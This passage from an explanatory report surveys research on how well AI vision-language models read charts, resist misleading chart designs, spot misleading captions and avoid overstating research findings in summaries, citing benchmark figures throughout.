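Real errors are often not independent. A model that misjudges the scale of an axis may get every value on that axis wrong, which concentrates the errors in fewer answers. If each answer requires five values, each read with 95 per cent accuracy, the share of fully correct answers could range from 75 per cent, if no two errors fell in the same answer, to 95 per cent, if the errors always occurred together. Independent errors would give about 77 per cent, which is close to the worst case.

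Errors clustered in some of the 2023 captions that Huang and colleagues checked. Overall, 52 per cent of sentences contained errors, and captions averaged about four and a half sentences. If errors had been independent and every caption of average length, about 96 per cent of captions would have contained at least one. The actual figure was 82 per cent, though differences in length probably account for part of the gap.

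Compounding also helps explain how Chartography scores could rise so fast. Suppose every task needed five independent readings and nothing else could go wrong. A model with 85 per cent accuracy on each reading would score about 44 per cent, and one with 94 per cent accuracy would score about 73 per cent. A moderate improvement in reading single values could then produce most of the gain between July and November. The real tasks vary in length and involve more than reading values, so this is only an illustration.

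Rounding too early adds to the problem. If a model reads 2.4 and 3.4 from a chart and rounds both before multiplying, it gets 6 instead of 8.16. Garre and colleagues saw several models round their intermediate readings even when the question asked for precision. They warn that such errors are easy to overlook because most of the written working is correct. Someone who checks only whether the formula and arithmetic make sense won't notice that the calculation starts from a misread value.

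### Longer reasoning and tools

Most current models have a setting that controls how much text they generate to work through a problem before answering. Garre and colleagues tested 12 models at both the default setting and a higher one. Eleven did better at the higher setting, but the median gain was only 4.5 percentage points. GPT-5.4 improved most, from 14.1 to 29.6 per cent, while Grok 4.5 fell from 17.3 to 16.7. Users who keep the default setting may therefore get less accurate readings than they would expect from leaderboards, which mostly show a model's best result. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, scored 39.5 per cent by default and 45.0 at its maximum.

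Extra reasoning brings limited gains because it cannot correct a misreading unless the model goes back to the image. In the failed attempts the researchers examined, models often kept reasoning from a misread value without rereading it. Some models produced more than 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt and still scored below cheaper models.

A model can also use tools to read a chart. An image tool lets it crop and enlarge part of the chart, which should help with thin flows and crowded labels. It can also use code to measure positions instead of judging them by eye. In the library chart, suppose the axis mark for 0 is 500 pixels from the top of the image and the mark for 100,000 is 100 pixels from it. The 400 pixels between them represent 100,000 visits, so each pixel represents 250 visits. If the code finds Northgate's last point 180 pixels from the top, the value is (500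 − 180) × 250 = 80,000. An error of one pixel changes the result by only 250 visits.

The model still has to specify what the code measures. If it picks Riverside's line by mistake, the code will return a precise value for the wrong library. The model also has to identify the type of scale. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the point halfway between 1 and 100 is 10. Code written for a linear axis would return 50.5. Measuring would not have helped with the riprap chart, where the correct answer depended on which value an engineer would use.

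Garre and colleagues ruled out tools so that their benchmark would test only visual reading, and they ask developers who allow tools to publish results with and without them. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answered 161 questions about scientific images three times each, with tools for running code and inspecting the images. In November the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 64 per cent and got 103 questions right on all three attempts. The questions differ from Chartography's, so comparing the two scores would not show how much the tools helped.

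How much a model inspected an image was a poor guide to its accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60 per cent and GPT-6.1 Sol 59 per cent, although Claude used its tools 3.6 times as often. More capable models generally used their tools less, and models often gave wrong answers even after examining an image at length. Users who see that a model has cropped, enlarged and measured a chart should still check the number it gives.

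## Are models fooled by charts that are designed to mislead?

Misleading charts often fool vision-language models, although newer models handle some designs well. On average, models from 2023 and 2024 did little better than random guessing on such charts. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about 70 per cent of questions about them correctly.

A misleading chart displays correct data in a distorted way, so an editor who checks the figures against their source will find nothing wrong. A reviewer who compares the model's answer with the chart may misread it in the same way the model did.

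### The main misleading designs

The best-known misleading design is the truncated axis, which starts above zero. Suppose a shop sold 100 bicycles last year and 115 this year. On an axis that starts at zero, the second bar is 15 per cent taller than the first. If the axis starts at 90, the bars are 10 and 25 units tall, so sales appear to have risen by 150 per cent.

If the axis starts at *k*, the bars for two values *a* and *b* have heights in the ratio (*b* − *k*) / (*a* − *k*). The distortion grows quickly as *k* approaches the smaller value. For the bicycles, the ratio is 1.3 if the axis starts at 50, 2.5 at 90 and 4 at 95. The axis labels are still correct, so a reader who uses them can work out the true difference.

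An inverted axis can be more misleading because it reverses the apparent direction of a trend. *Navigating the Mirage* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a published chart of gun deaths in Florida whose vertical axis had zero at the top, so the line went down as deaths went up.

The other designs below come from tests of models in *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) and *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2026).

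| Design | What the designer does | False impression |
|---|---|---|
| Dual axis | Gives two lines separate vertical scales | Unrelated quantities seem to move together |
| Distorted aspect ratio | Stretches or squashes the whole chart | A trend looks steeper or flatter |
| 3D effects | Tilts a pie or bar chart | The nearest parts look larger |
| Disproportionate size | Scales a bubble's radius, not its area, to the value | Twice the value looks four times as large |
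| Wrong chart type | Joins separate categories with a line | There seems to be a trend |
| Confusing colours | Uses shades with no clear order, or nearly identical ones | Regions on a map look more or less alike than they are |
| Inconsistent intervals | Spaces uneven values, such as 10, 20, 40 and 45, evenly | The slope changes where the data do not |
| Misrepresentation | Draws bars or slices that do not match their printed values | A small share looks large |
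| Cherry-picking | Shows only part of the data | That part seems to stand for the whole |

Unlike other misleading techniques, cherry-picking can produce a chart that breaks no design rule. A caption can also mislead, even when the chart is sound. One catalogue of misleading charts lists 74 problems, so any test covers only some of them.

Truncated axes are well known, but they may not be the most common way charts mislead. *Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, 2025) introduces Misviz, a benchmark of 2,604 real charts, about 70 per cent of them misleading. Misrepresentation appeared in 32 per cent of the charts, 3D effects in 14 per cent and truncated axes in 9 per cent. Many of the charts came from websites that collect bad examples, where people may prefer to post the most absurd ones, so the shares could differ in newspapers or company reports.

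### Models and people on the same tests

Tonglet and colleagues' *Protecting multimodal large language models* tested 19 models from 2023 and 2024 on 143 questions about misleading charts and 124 about sound ones. The misleading charts covered 17 designs. The models' average accuracy was 26.4 per cent on the misleading charts, where random guessing would have scored 25.6 per cent, and about 50 per cent on the sound charts.

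The models scored close to chance, but they were mostly drawing the conclusion that the misleading design suggested rather than guessing. In a follow-up, three of them wrote out their reasoning on 30 misleading charts. Of their 58 wrong answers, 47 came from the misleading design and 11 from mistakes in arithmetic.

Misleading charts fool people too. Two of the tests in the study, CALVI and CHARTOM, began as tests for human readers, so earlier research provides human scores for comparison:

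| Test | People, sound charts | People, misleading charts | Models, sound charts | Models, misleading charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALVI | 80% | 39% | 52% | 24% |
| CHARTOM | 89% | 49% | 48% | 22% |

People lost about 40 points on each test and the models lost between 26 and 28, but both lost roughly half of their original scores. On this evidence, the models of 2023 and 2024 weren't fooled much more easily than people, but they were worse at reading charts to begin with.

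People and models were not always misled by the same designs. When a chart represented values by area, people answered 91.5 per cent of questions correctly and the models 7.4 per cent. With dual axes, the models did better, answering 35.5 per cent correctly compared with 16.1 per cent for people. Both struggled with 3D effects. These comparisons rest on very few charts, five for area and eight for dual axes, so one unusually hard chart could change the results a lot. If the pattern holds, a person and a model checking the same chart could catch some of each other's errors.

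The models scored higher on the study's 42 real charts, averaging 34.7 per cent, but this may be partly because they had memorized the facts. Tonglet and colleagues picked out 22 questions that someone with good general knowledge might answer without a chart. GPT-4o got 77 per cent of them right with the chart and 50 per cent without it. Memorized facts protect a model against misleading charts about well-known past events, but not against misleading charts of new data, such as last month's sales figures.

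### Newer models

More recent models do better on misleading charts, but they have also improved on sound ones, so a large gap remains. On the same questions, GPT-5 mini, from 2025, scored 53.2 per cent on misleading charts and 81.5 per cent on sound ones, a gap of 28 points compared with the older models' average of 24. The best score on misleading charts was 55.9 per cent, from a model listed as GPT-5 in the study's table but as GPT-4.1 in its text. The same model scored 89.5 per cent on sound charts.

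The newest model with accuracy figures of this kind is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Zhang and colleagues tested on two sets of misleading charts. They separated answers that fell for the trap, meaning that they matched the false impression, from other mistakes:

| Set | Correct | Fell for the trap | Wrong for another reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading ChartQA (305 questions) | 70.5% | 19.3% | 10.2% |
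| Charts from earlier research on human readers (110) | 68.2% | 14.5% | 17.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and lighter model, scored 67.2 and 62.7 per cent on the same two sets, only three to five points behind the newer model. Progress on ordinary charts over the same period might suggest a much larger gap.

None of these studies tested a model released since mid-2026. Scores on professional charts jumped between July and November, so chart reading has improved since then, but resistance to misleading designs may not have improved as much, because a model can read every mark accurately and still be misled by the chart's overall shape. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*, published in October 2026, extends the testing to AI agents that come across misleading charts while carrying out tasks on the web.

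### The effect of a single change

A model that answers wrongly about a misleading chart might have got the sound version wrong too, so the error alone doesn't prove that the design misled it. To isolate the effect of the design, Mahbub and colleagues built VisDeception, a benchmark of 800 pairs of charts, with 100 pairs for each of eight misleading designs. Both charts in a pair show the same data, but one has a single misleading change. The article sometimes gives the number of pairs as 1,600, which is the number of images. Its text also names some models that are missing from its results, so the results tables are the better guide.

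Ten models answered the same question about both charts in each pair, with no hint that anything might be wrong. Every question had seven ordered answer choices, for example from "strong decrease" to "strong increase". The correct answer came from the data table, so the chart's design could not affect it.

The Deception Score measures how much further a model's answers are from the truth when the chart is misleading:

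Deception Score = (1/*N*) × Σ (|*M* − *G*| − |*O* − *G*|)

For each pair, *G* is the number of the correct answer, *O* is the model's answer for the original chart and *M* is its answer for the misleading one. The formula averages the increase in error over all *N* pairs. Suppose the question is how much two bars differ. For a difference of about 15 per cent, as with the bicycles, the correct answer is option 3. A model that chooses option 4 for the original chart and option 6 for the truncated one is off by 1 and then by 3, so this pair contributes 3 − 1 = 2 to the average. A score of 0 means the misleading charts added no error on average, and a negative score means the model did better on them.

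These are some of the scores:

| Model | All eight designs | Inverted axis | Truncated axis | Wrong chart type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 0.25 | 2.57 | 0.00 | −0.17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.42 | 2.19 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 1.97 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.62 | 2.11 | 0.15 | 1.80 |

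Inverted axes had by far the largest effect. Every model except the two Gemini models scored between 1.97 and 2.61 on them. Reading a slight rise as a slight fall is an error of two steps on the seven-point scale, and reversing a moderate trend is an error of four. An average of about 2 therefore suggests the models reversed the trend very often. Inverted axes account for about half of GPT-4o's total score and nearly two thirds of Claude Haiku 4.5's.

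The Gemini 2.5 models were much harder to fool but not immune. In one example, flipping the axis led Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe a moderate increase as a moderate decrease. Gemini 2.5 Flash also got about a third of Zhang and colleagues' questions wrong. Their question sets include problems that VisDeception leaves out, such as cherry-picking, so a low Deception Score shows resistance only to the eight designs VisDeception tests, not to misleading charts in general.

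A model that reads charts poorly can also get a low score. Qwen3-VL 2B, the smallest model in the test, had a better overall score than the larger models in its family. On truncated and dual axes it scored exactly 0, probably because it gave the same answers whichever version it was shown. A model that picked option 4 every time would also score 0 without reading the charts.

The results for some designs depend on how the researchers set up the test. Distorted aspect ratios affected nine of ten models in *The Perils of Chart Deception*, the shorter study that grew into VisDeception, but had a statistically significant effect on only one model in the larger benchmark. Inverted axes were the most damaging design in both.

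### Do models notice the distortion when asked?

Warning users that a chart is misleading would help them more than correctly answering one question about it, because they would know to be careful with the rest of the chart. A useful warning system has to catch misleading charts without flagging too many sound ones. Current models are much better at catching misleading charts than at avoiding false alarms.

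For Misviz, Tonglet and colleagues gave nine models the definitions of 12 misleading designs and asked which of them, if any, each chart contained. GPT-4.1 was best at telling misleading charts from sound ones, with 84.1 per cent accuracy, but calling every chart misleading would have scored about 69 per cent. GPT-4.1 caught 94 per cent of the misleading charts but, judging by its published scores, it also flagged nearly four in ten sound ones.

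Naming the problem was harder. OpenAI's o3 did best, identifying the exact set of misleading designs in 58.8 per cent of misleading charts. In a sample of 30 errors by GPT-4.1, 14 came from misapplying a definition. For example, it reported a dual axis because a chart had several lines, although they all shared one axis. Another ten came from misjudging the size of bars or slices. The answer key is also open to debate, because the people who labelled some of the charts, all of whom had PhDs, agreed only moderately on which designs were present.

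Newer models also raised many false alarms. Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, tested three models that read ordinary charts well. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, answered 94 per cent of questions on a standard type of chart-literacy test correctly. The researchers then gave the models a list of misleading designs and asked them to identify any in 2,855 misleading charts and 285 corrected ones. Dividing the number of wrongly reported problems by the number of charts gives these averages:

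| Model | False alarms per misleading chart | False alarms per corrected chart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.53 | 1.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.82 | 2.19 |

Removing the misleading element hardly changed the number of false alarms, which rose slightly for two of the models. Some of these alarms may have been fair, since a corrected chart can have other faults and the most common complaint, that something was too small, is partly a matter of taste. Still, a user who got two warnings about a corrected chart would have little reason to trust the next warning.

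The list may cause some of the false alarms, since a model given a list of possible faults may be more likely to report some. Blasilli and Angelini tested 16 models with a less specific prompt on 2,336 tweets about COVID-19, half of which contained misleading charts. The prompt did not list any errors, but it included the statement that the chart "may or may not be misleading", which is still more of a hint than most users would give.

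The models did poorly, scoring between 0.04 and 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4, the best of them, caught 86 per cent of the misleading charts but also flagged about 67 per cent of the sound ones. Gemma 3 called 99.7 per cent of all the charts misleading. The models also gave similar explanations for both kinds of chart, so a user could not easily tell a justified warning from a false one by reading the reasons.

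Such a high rate of false alarms would be a bigger problem in practice, because most charts are sound. About 24 per cent of the tweets in the full collection that the sample came from were misleading. With that share of misleading tweets, only about 29 per cent of GPT-5.4's warnings would be correct.

GPT-4.1 did better on Misviz than the newer GPT-5.4 did on the tweets, probably because the tweets were a harder test. Many of them misled through cherry-picking or an unsupported claim about causes, which often leaves no visible fault in the chart. The sound and misleading tweets also covered the same subject on the same platform. In Misviz, the sound charts came from a forum for attractive charts and the misleading ones came mostly from collections of bad charts, so models may have told some of them apart by their general appearance.

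### Do they notice when nobody asks?

Most people who upload a chart ask what it shows, not whether it is misleading. There is less evidence on whether models point out misleading charts without being asked. Panda (2026), in *Making AI Agents Evaluate Misleading Charts without Nudging*, had an AI agent rate deliberately flawed charts for beauty and readability. The charts had decorative clutter, manipulated axes or distorted proportions. The agent's instructions did not mention any flaws, and its ratings often stayed fairly high.

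This is only weak evidence that the agent missed the flaws. A bar chart with a truncated axis can be attractive and easy to read, so a high rating for either quality might be reasonable. A better test would be to ask the agent for plain summaries of the charts and count how many mention the distortion.

VisDeception comes closer to ordinary use because its questions contain no hint of deception. In one experiment, Mahbub and colleagues asked models to describe each chart's structure before answering and gave them an optional space for remarks. The models often used it to point out inverted or truncated axes unprompted. But noticing a distortion did not always prevent misreadings. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes noted that an axis was inverted and then described the trend as if it were not.

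Telling a model how a chart misleads may not help much either. Tonglet and colleagues added a warning to the question, describing the chart's misleading design. For the three models they tested, accuracy rose by at most 4.9 points, which was not statistically significant. All three were small models from 2024, and a current one might make better use of the warning.

### Repairs and what they cost

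If a model still relies on how a chart looks after a warning, one solution is to extract the data into a table and have a language model answer from the table alone. For the bicycle chart, the table would list 100 and 115, so the truncated axis would no longer matter.

Table extraction was the most effective of the six repairs that Tonglet and colleagues compared. It raised the three small models' accuracy on misleading charts by 15.4 to 19.6 points. However, it lowered two models' accuracy on sound charts by up to 8.5 points, because some of the tables contained errors or left out information. Giving a model both the table and the original image brought no significant gain, and the models tended to rely on the image.

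The method depends on getting the right numbers, which some misleading designs make very difficult. The researchers checked the tables that one of the models, InternVL2.5-8B, produced for each design:

| Design | Correct tables |
|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 86% |
| Truncated axis | 81% |
| Inverted axis | 15% |
| 3D effects | 8% |
| Dual axis | 0% |

Table extraction therefore works well for truncated axes but poorly for inverted axes, which had the largest effect in VisDeception. It also cannot fix cherry-picking, because the table leaves out the same data as the chart.

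In a further method, redrawing, a language model writes code that plots the extracted table as a new chart with standard settings, so the axis normally runs in the usual direction with even intervals. The vision-language model then answers from the new chart. This raised accuracy on misleading charts by about 10 and 15 points for two of the small models and by only 2 for the third. It caused no significant loss on sound charts, so it may be the safer choice when most charts are sound. But it still depends on the extracted table, and if the table is wrong, the new chart will be wrong too but look normal.

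These repairs may be of little use to stronger models. With GPT-5 mini, table extraction lowered accuracy by 9 points on misleading charts and 20 on sound ones, and redrawing made little difference. In the table method, a small language model weaker than GPT-5 mini answered the questions, so using a stronger one might have avoided much of the loss. Zhang and colleagues also found little benefit with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small but more recent model. On Misleading ChartQA, table extraction raised its accuracy by less than 4 points and redrawing lowered it slightly.

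A structured description of a chart includes information that a table leaves out. In Mahbub and colleagues' version, the first step is to record the chart type, the values, the range and direction of each axis, and whether the chart is in 3D. The second is to answer the question using both this description and the original image. The instructions do not mention deception, so they do not need updating for every new trick.

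This lowered the Deception Score for eight of the ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 0.099 to 0.024 and GPT-4o's from 0.502 to 0.255. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL 2B rose slightly. When Gemini 2.5 Flash failed, it had either reconstructed the values incorrectly or ignored a correct description. Even GPT-4o's score for inverted axes fell only from 1.97 to 1.35, so the model must still have misread many of them.

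A repair can lower the Deception Score by making a model worse at reading sound charts, because the score subtracts the error on sound charts from the error on misleading ones. Detecting this side effect requires measuring accuracy on each kind of chart separately.

Zhang and colleagues combined several of these ideas in a system called ChartCynics. It enlarges the title, legend and axes, and checks them against a list of misleading designs before it receives the question. This order is meant to keep an early guess at the answer from biasing the check. Separately, the system extracts the printed text and numbers. A final step compares the results of both steps and has to explain why the tempting answer is wrong.

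With ChartCynics, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 70.5 to 81.3 per cent on one set and from 68.2 to 86.4 on the other. The share of questions on which the chart misled it fell from 19.3 to 9.5 per cent and from 14.5 to 2.7. The much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B gained even more when it was also given extra training. On Misleading ChartQA, ChartCynics alone raised its accuracy from 45.6 to 60.7 per cent, and the extra training raised it to 74.4. The training examples came from the same benchmark, which probably made that test easier. But accuracy also rose on the other set, from 35.5 to 47.5 per cent with ChartCynics alone and to 64.5 with the extra training.

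It is less clear whether ChartCynics reduces accuracy on ordinary charts. The version without extra training answered 94 per cent of questions about 122 sound charts correctly, compared with 89 per cent for ChartMoE, an older model specialised in charts. A comparison with the same model without ChartCynics would be more useful. The system also runs several steps for every question, which takes more time and computing power than asking the model directly.

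Organisations that make their own charts can check them with a linter, a program that tests a chart against fixed rules, such as whether a bar chart's axis starts at zero. Tonglet and colleagues tested their linter on computer-generated charts with known axis details, and 99.7 per cent of the charts it flagged were misleading. It found only about half of the misleading charts, because it had rules for six of the 12 misleading designs. On real charts, where another program had to read the axes from the image, it caught just 20 per cent of the misleading ones. A linter therefore works best inside the software that draws the chart, where it can warn the designer before anyone else sees the chart.

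## Can a model get the numbers right and still mislead?

A summary can quote every figure correctly and still leave readers with a false belief. This can happen even when the chart isn't misleading and the model reads it perfectly, so getting better at reading axes and legends won't be enough to stop models from making interpretation errors.

### Five common interpretation errors

To claim that a training scheme lowered a town's unemployment is to infer a cause from a correlation, since many other things happened at about the same time.

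A summary can also mislead by starting from a convenient year. Unemployment in that town was 6 per cent in 2019, 9 per cent in 2021 and 5 per cent in 2024. "Down by almost half since 2021" and "down by one point since 2019" are both correct, but starting at the peak makes the improvement look much bigger.

A model's summary often omits uncertainty because many charts don't show it. If the 2024 rate comes from a survey with a margin of error of 1.5 points, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5 to 6.5 per cent. Unemployment may not have fallen since 2019, but a summary based only on the line would present the fall as certain.

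A seemingly harmless shortening can turn a finding about a sample into a general claim. Suppose a trial found that a drug lowered blood pressure in 200 men in their fifties. Shortening this to "The drug lowers blood pressure" extends the claim to women, younger men and everyone else the researchers did not test.

The remaining error is to give a relative risk without the absolute risk. Suppose a disease affects 2 in 10,000 people who do not take a certain medicine and 3 in 10,000 who do. The relative increase is (3 − 2) / 2, or 50 per cent. The absolute increase is one extra case in 10,000 people, or 0.01 percentage points. Both figures are correct, but "50 per cent" sounds far more alarming, and it would be the same for much more common diseases:

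| Risk without the medicine | Risk with the medicine | Relative increase | Extra cases per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 50% | 1 |
| 200 in 10,000 | 300 in 10,000 | 50% | 100 |
| 2,000 in 10,000 | 3,000 in 10,000 | 50% | 1,000 |

The absolute increase equals the starting risk multiplied by the relative increase, so a patient who knows only the relative increase cannot work out how much their risk rises. The absolute figure can also mislead, by making a harm seem negligible. A medicine that causes one extra case per 10,000 people would produce 2,000 extra cases if 20 million people took it. A good summary gives both the relative and the absolute increase.

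A bar chart of the two risks would show one bar 1.5 times as tall as the other, even with an axis that starts at zero. A linter would flag nothing, and a chart benchmark would mark "50 per cent" correct.

Experts can also cause this kind of confusion. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gives the example of processed meat, which the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified as a cause of cancer in 2015. The classification concerned whether processed meat can cause cancer, not how much it raises the risk. The announcement caused so much alarm largely because it did not make this clear.

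### Can models spot bad reasoning in a caption?

Lalai, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *When Visuals Aren't the Problem*, tested how well models recognise misleading captions. They collected 3,015 charts with captions, mostly from X and Reddit. Only the caption was misleading in 793 pairs, only the chart in 1,110, both in 501 and neither in 611. The researchers used an existing list of seven caption errors:

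| Caption error | What the writer does |
|---|---|
| Cherry-picking | Highlights the data that fit a claim and ignores the rest |
| Causal inference | Treats a correlation as a cause |
| Arbitrary threshold | Judges the data against a cutoff with no recognised basis |
| Statistical nuance | Ignores uncertainty, baselines or comparison groups |
| Incorrect reading | Misstates a value or trend |
| Data validity | Casts doubt on the data without good evidence |
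| Misrepresented studies | Exaggerates research or cites it selectively |

All the categories except "incorrect reading" are interpretation errors. Reporting relative risk without absolute risk has no category of its own but would fit best under statistical nuance. One caption in the set used a single day with more than 13,000 vaccinations in South Africa to claim that herd immunity was close. This is cherry-picking, because one good day is weak evidence about the months that follow.

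A second list covers seven design errors, such as truncated and dual axes. Eight models received the definitions and answered two questions about each pair, one on caption errors and one on design errors. Newer models have since replaced most of these models. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of errors a model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The last two columns give the share of the 611 sound pairs in which the model wrongly reported an error.

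| Model | F1, misleading captions | F1, misleading charts | False caption alarms | False design alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.50 | 0.69 | 17% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.54 | 0.67 | 48% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.49 | 0.68 | 81% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 38% | 58% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.50 | 0.68 | 65% | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 0.49 | 0.58 | 38% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.22 | 0.28 | 13% | 18% |
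| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, trained on charts | 0.17 | 0.28 | 23% | 23% |

Every model did better on misleading charts than on misleading captions. Part of the gap probably comes from the task, since the image shows a second axis but not the data that cherry-picking leaves out. People might well show the same gap.

False alarms were common for both kinds of error. Gemini 3 Pro found nothing wrong with 47 per cent of the sound pairs, GPT-5 with 30 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash with only 4 per cent. The older Qwen models raised fewer false alarms, mainly because they reported few errors of any kind. The instructions described the errors as ways of spreading misinformation, which may have encouraged false alarms, but more neutral wording made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores.

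GPT-5's warnings were much more reliable for some caption errors than for others. In the pairs where only the caption was misleading, GPT-5 found 83 per cent of the unsupported causal claims, and 82 per cent of its warnings about them were correct. Words such as "impact" often signal these claims. Across the full set, it found 98 per cent of the failures of statistical nuance, but only 7 per cent of its warnings about them were correct. Some of the warnings counted as wrong may have been fair, since a caption that infers a cause often ignores comparison groups too. Even so, GPT-5 gave the same warning for 31 per cent of the sound pairs.

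The overall scores may also overstate how well the models would do in practice. For the pairs in which both parts were misleading, Lalai and colleagues wrote new captions to illustrate particular errors. GPT-5 found 93 per cent of the arbitrary thresholds in these captions, but only 16 per cent of those in captions people had posted on X. The other large models showed a similar drop. Real captions seldom state the threshold as plainly as captions written for a test do.

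### Research summaries that claim too much

Detecting an error in someone else's caption is a different task from avoiding it in a summary. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested the second skill. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles by ten models and looked for three changes that broaden a result:

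- A claim about a limited group becomes a claim about a whole category, as when "some patients" becomes "patients".
- A result in the past tense moves into the present, so "the treatment reduced pain" becomes "the treatment reduces pain".
- A description becomes a recommendation.

One original conclusion was that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. It omitted the dose, the time limit and the comparison with a placebo, and it added the word "safe".

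Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. Most models' summaries contained many more, and asking for accuracy usually made matters worse:

| Source | Broad conclusions, simple request | Broad conclusions, request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 of 100 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
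| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The request for accuracy included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies might have made them more likely, much as people told not to think of an elephant tend to think of one, but they did not test this explanation. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero reduced broad conclusions, but many chatbots don't let users change it.

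The researchers also compared models with experts who summarise medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*. They report that the models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations. But that figure is an odds ratio of 4.85, not a ratio of probabilities. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it does not. If 20 per cent of the experts' summaries contained a broad generalisation, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives the models odds of about 1.21, or 55 per cent of summaries, which is less than three times the experts' share.

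The difference is larger for LLaMA 3.3. The paper describes its summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain broad conclusions, but 89 is only about four and a half times 20. The table clearly shows that the models did broaden conclusions, but a model that repeated "39 times" would pass on the researchers' exaggeration.

A change of tense does not always make a claim false, since a broad statement can be justified if enough evidence supports it. Peters and Chin-Yee measured how closely the summaries kept to the scope of the originals and did not check whether the evidence supported the broader claims. They object that a user who asks for a summary has not asked the model to extend the findings.

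A change of tense seems to affect how widely readers think a finding applies. In *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), 432 people rated 18 research conclusions, with different people seeing different wordings of each. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them too. On a five-point scale of how widely a finding applied, ratings averaged 0.36 points lower for the past tense than for a general statement in the present, a modest effect.

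ChatGPT-5 rated the general statements 0.25 points higher than laypeople did on how widely they apply, and about one point higher on credibility. Psychologists and biomedical researchers were more cautious than laypeople on both measures. In a separate question about how to report a typical finding, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare general statement 52 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people. Most people preferred "this study suggests", and so did DeepSeek. This is indirect evidence about summaries, since a model might choose one wording in a survey and use another when it writes a summary.

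### How "may" becomes "is"

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five newer models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, rephrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether the original or the new version of each sentence expressed more certainty, if either did, without being told which was which.

In one case, a radiologist listed chronic lung disease as one possible cause of extra space behind a patient's breastbone. Qwen3 8B's paraphrase attributed the space to the disease. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase could start treating an illness the patient does not have.

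Simple paraphrasing changed the certainty of 37.5 to 64 per cent of the scientific findings. When the models rewrote the findings as newspaper reports, the figure reached about 75 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Gemini 3.1 model. Both tended to use stronger verbs, such as "discovered". Paraphrasing changed the certainty of a smaller share of radiology sentences (24 to 38 per cent). Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it.

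The errors can accumulate. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of a radiology sentence in 20 per cent of cases after one paraphrase, and in 40 per cent after five in a row. Instructions to preserve certainty reduced the problem but did not remove it. A claim that passes from a report to a summary and then to a press release could come to sound more certain in the same way.

These percentages are approximate, because the study's human raters agreed only weakly about which of two sentences was more certain. GPT-5.4 mini matched the average human judgment better than a typical individual did, so the general direction of the results is more reliable than the exact rates. People also inflate findings, and Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 30 per cent of findings were stated more strongly after passing through the media.

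A faithful summary can still overstate a result if its source does. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used an OpenAI model to compare the strength of claims in different parts of research articles. Outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts tended to make stronger claims than discussion sections. A model that can read only the free abstract may therefore miss cautions that appear later in the article.

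Models also have trouble describing probabilities in words. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave nine models sets of simulated predictions, such as the chance of a flood or of cancer. The models had to describe each chance with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and choose another phrase for how certain the prediction was. The models usually gave the same answer when asked again, but their choices often contradicted each other. A model might call one event "likely" and a more probable one "unlikely".

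The models did much worse at describing uncertainty than at describing likelihood. Giving them the exact statistics did not solve the problem, which suggests that they struggled to choose the words rather than to calculate from the data. Seven of the nine were open models, mostly small, but the test also included GPT-5.4.

The uncertainty task may also have been unusually hard. For a predicted chance of around 45 per cent, the typical spread was about 7 percentage points in the least certain cases and under 2 in the most certain. A person could reasonably call all these predictions "highly certain", but the scoring penalised models that used only a few of the phrases.

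### When the numbers are already in cells

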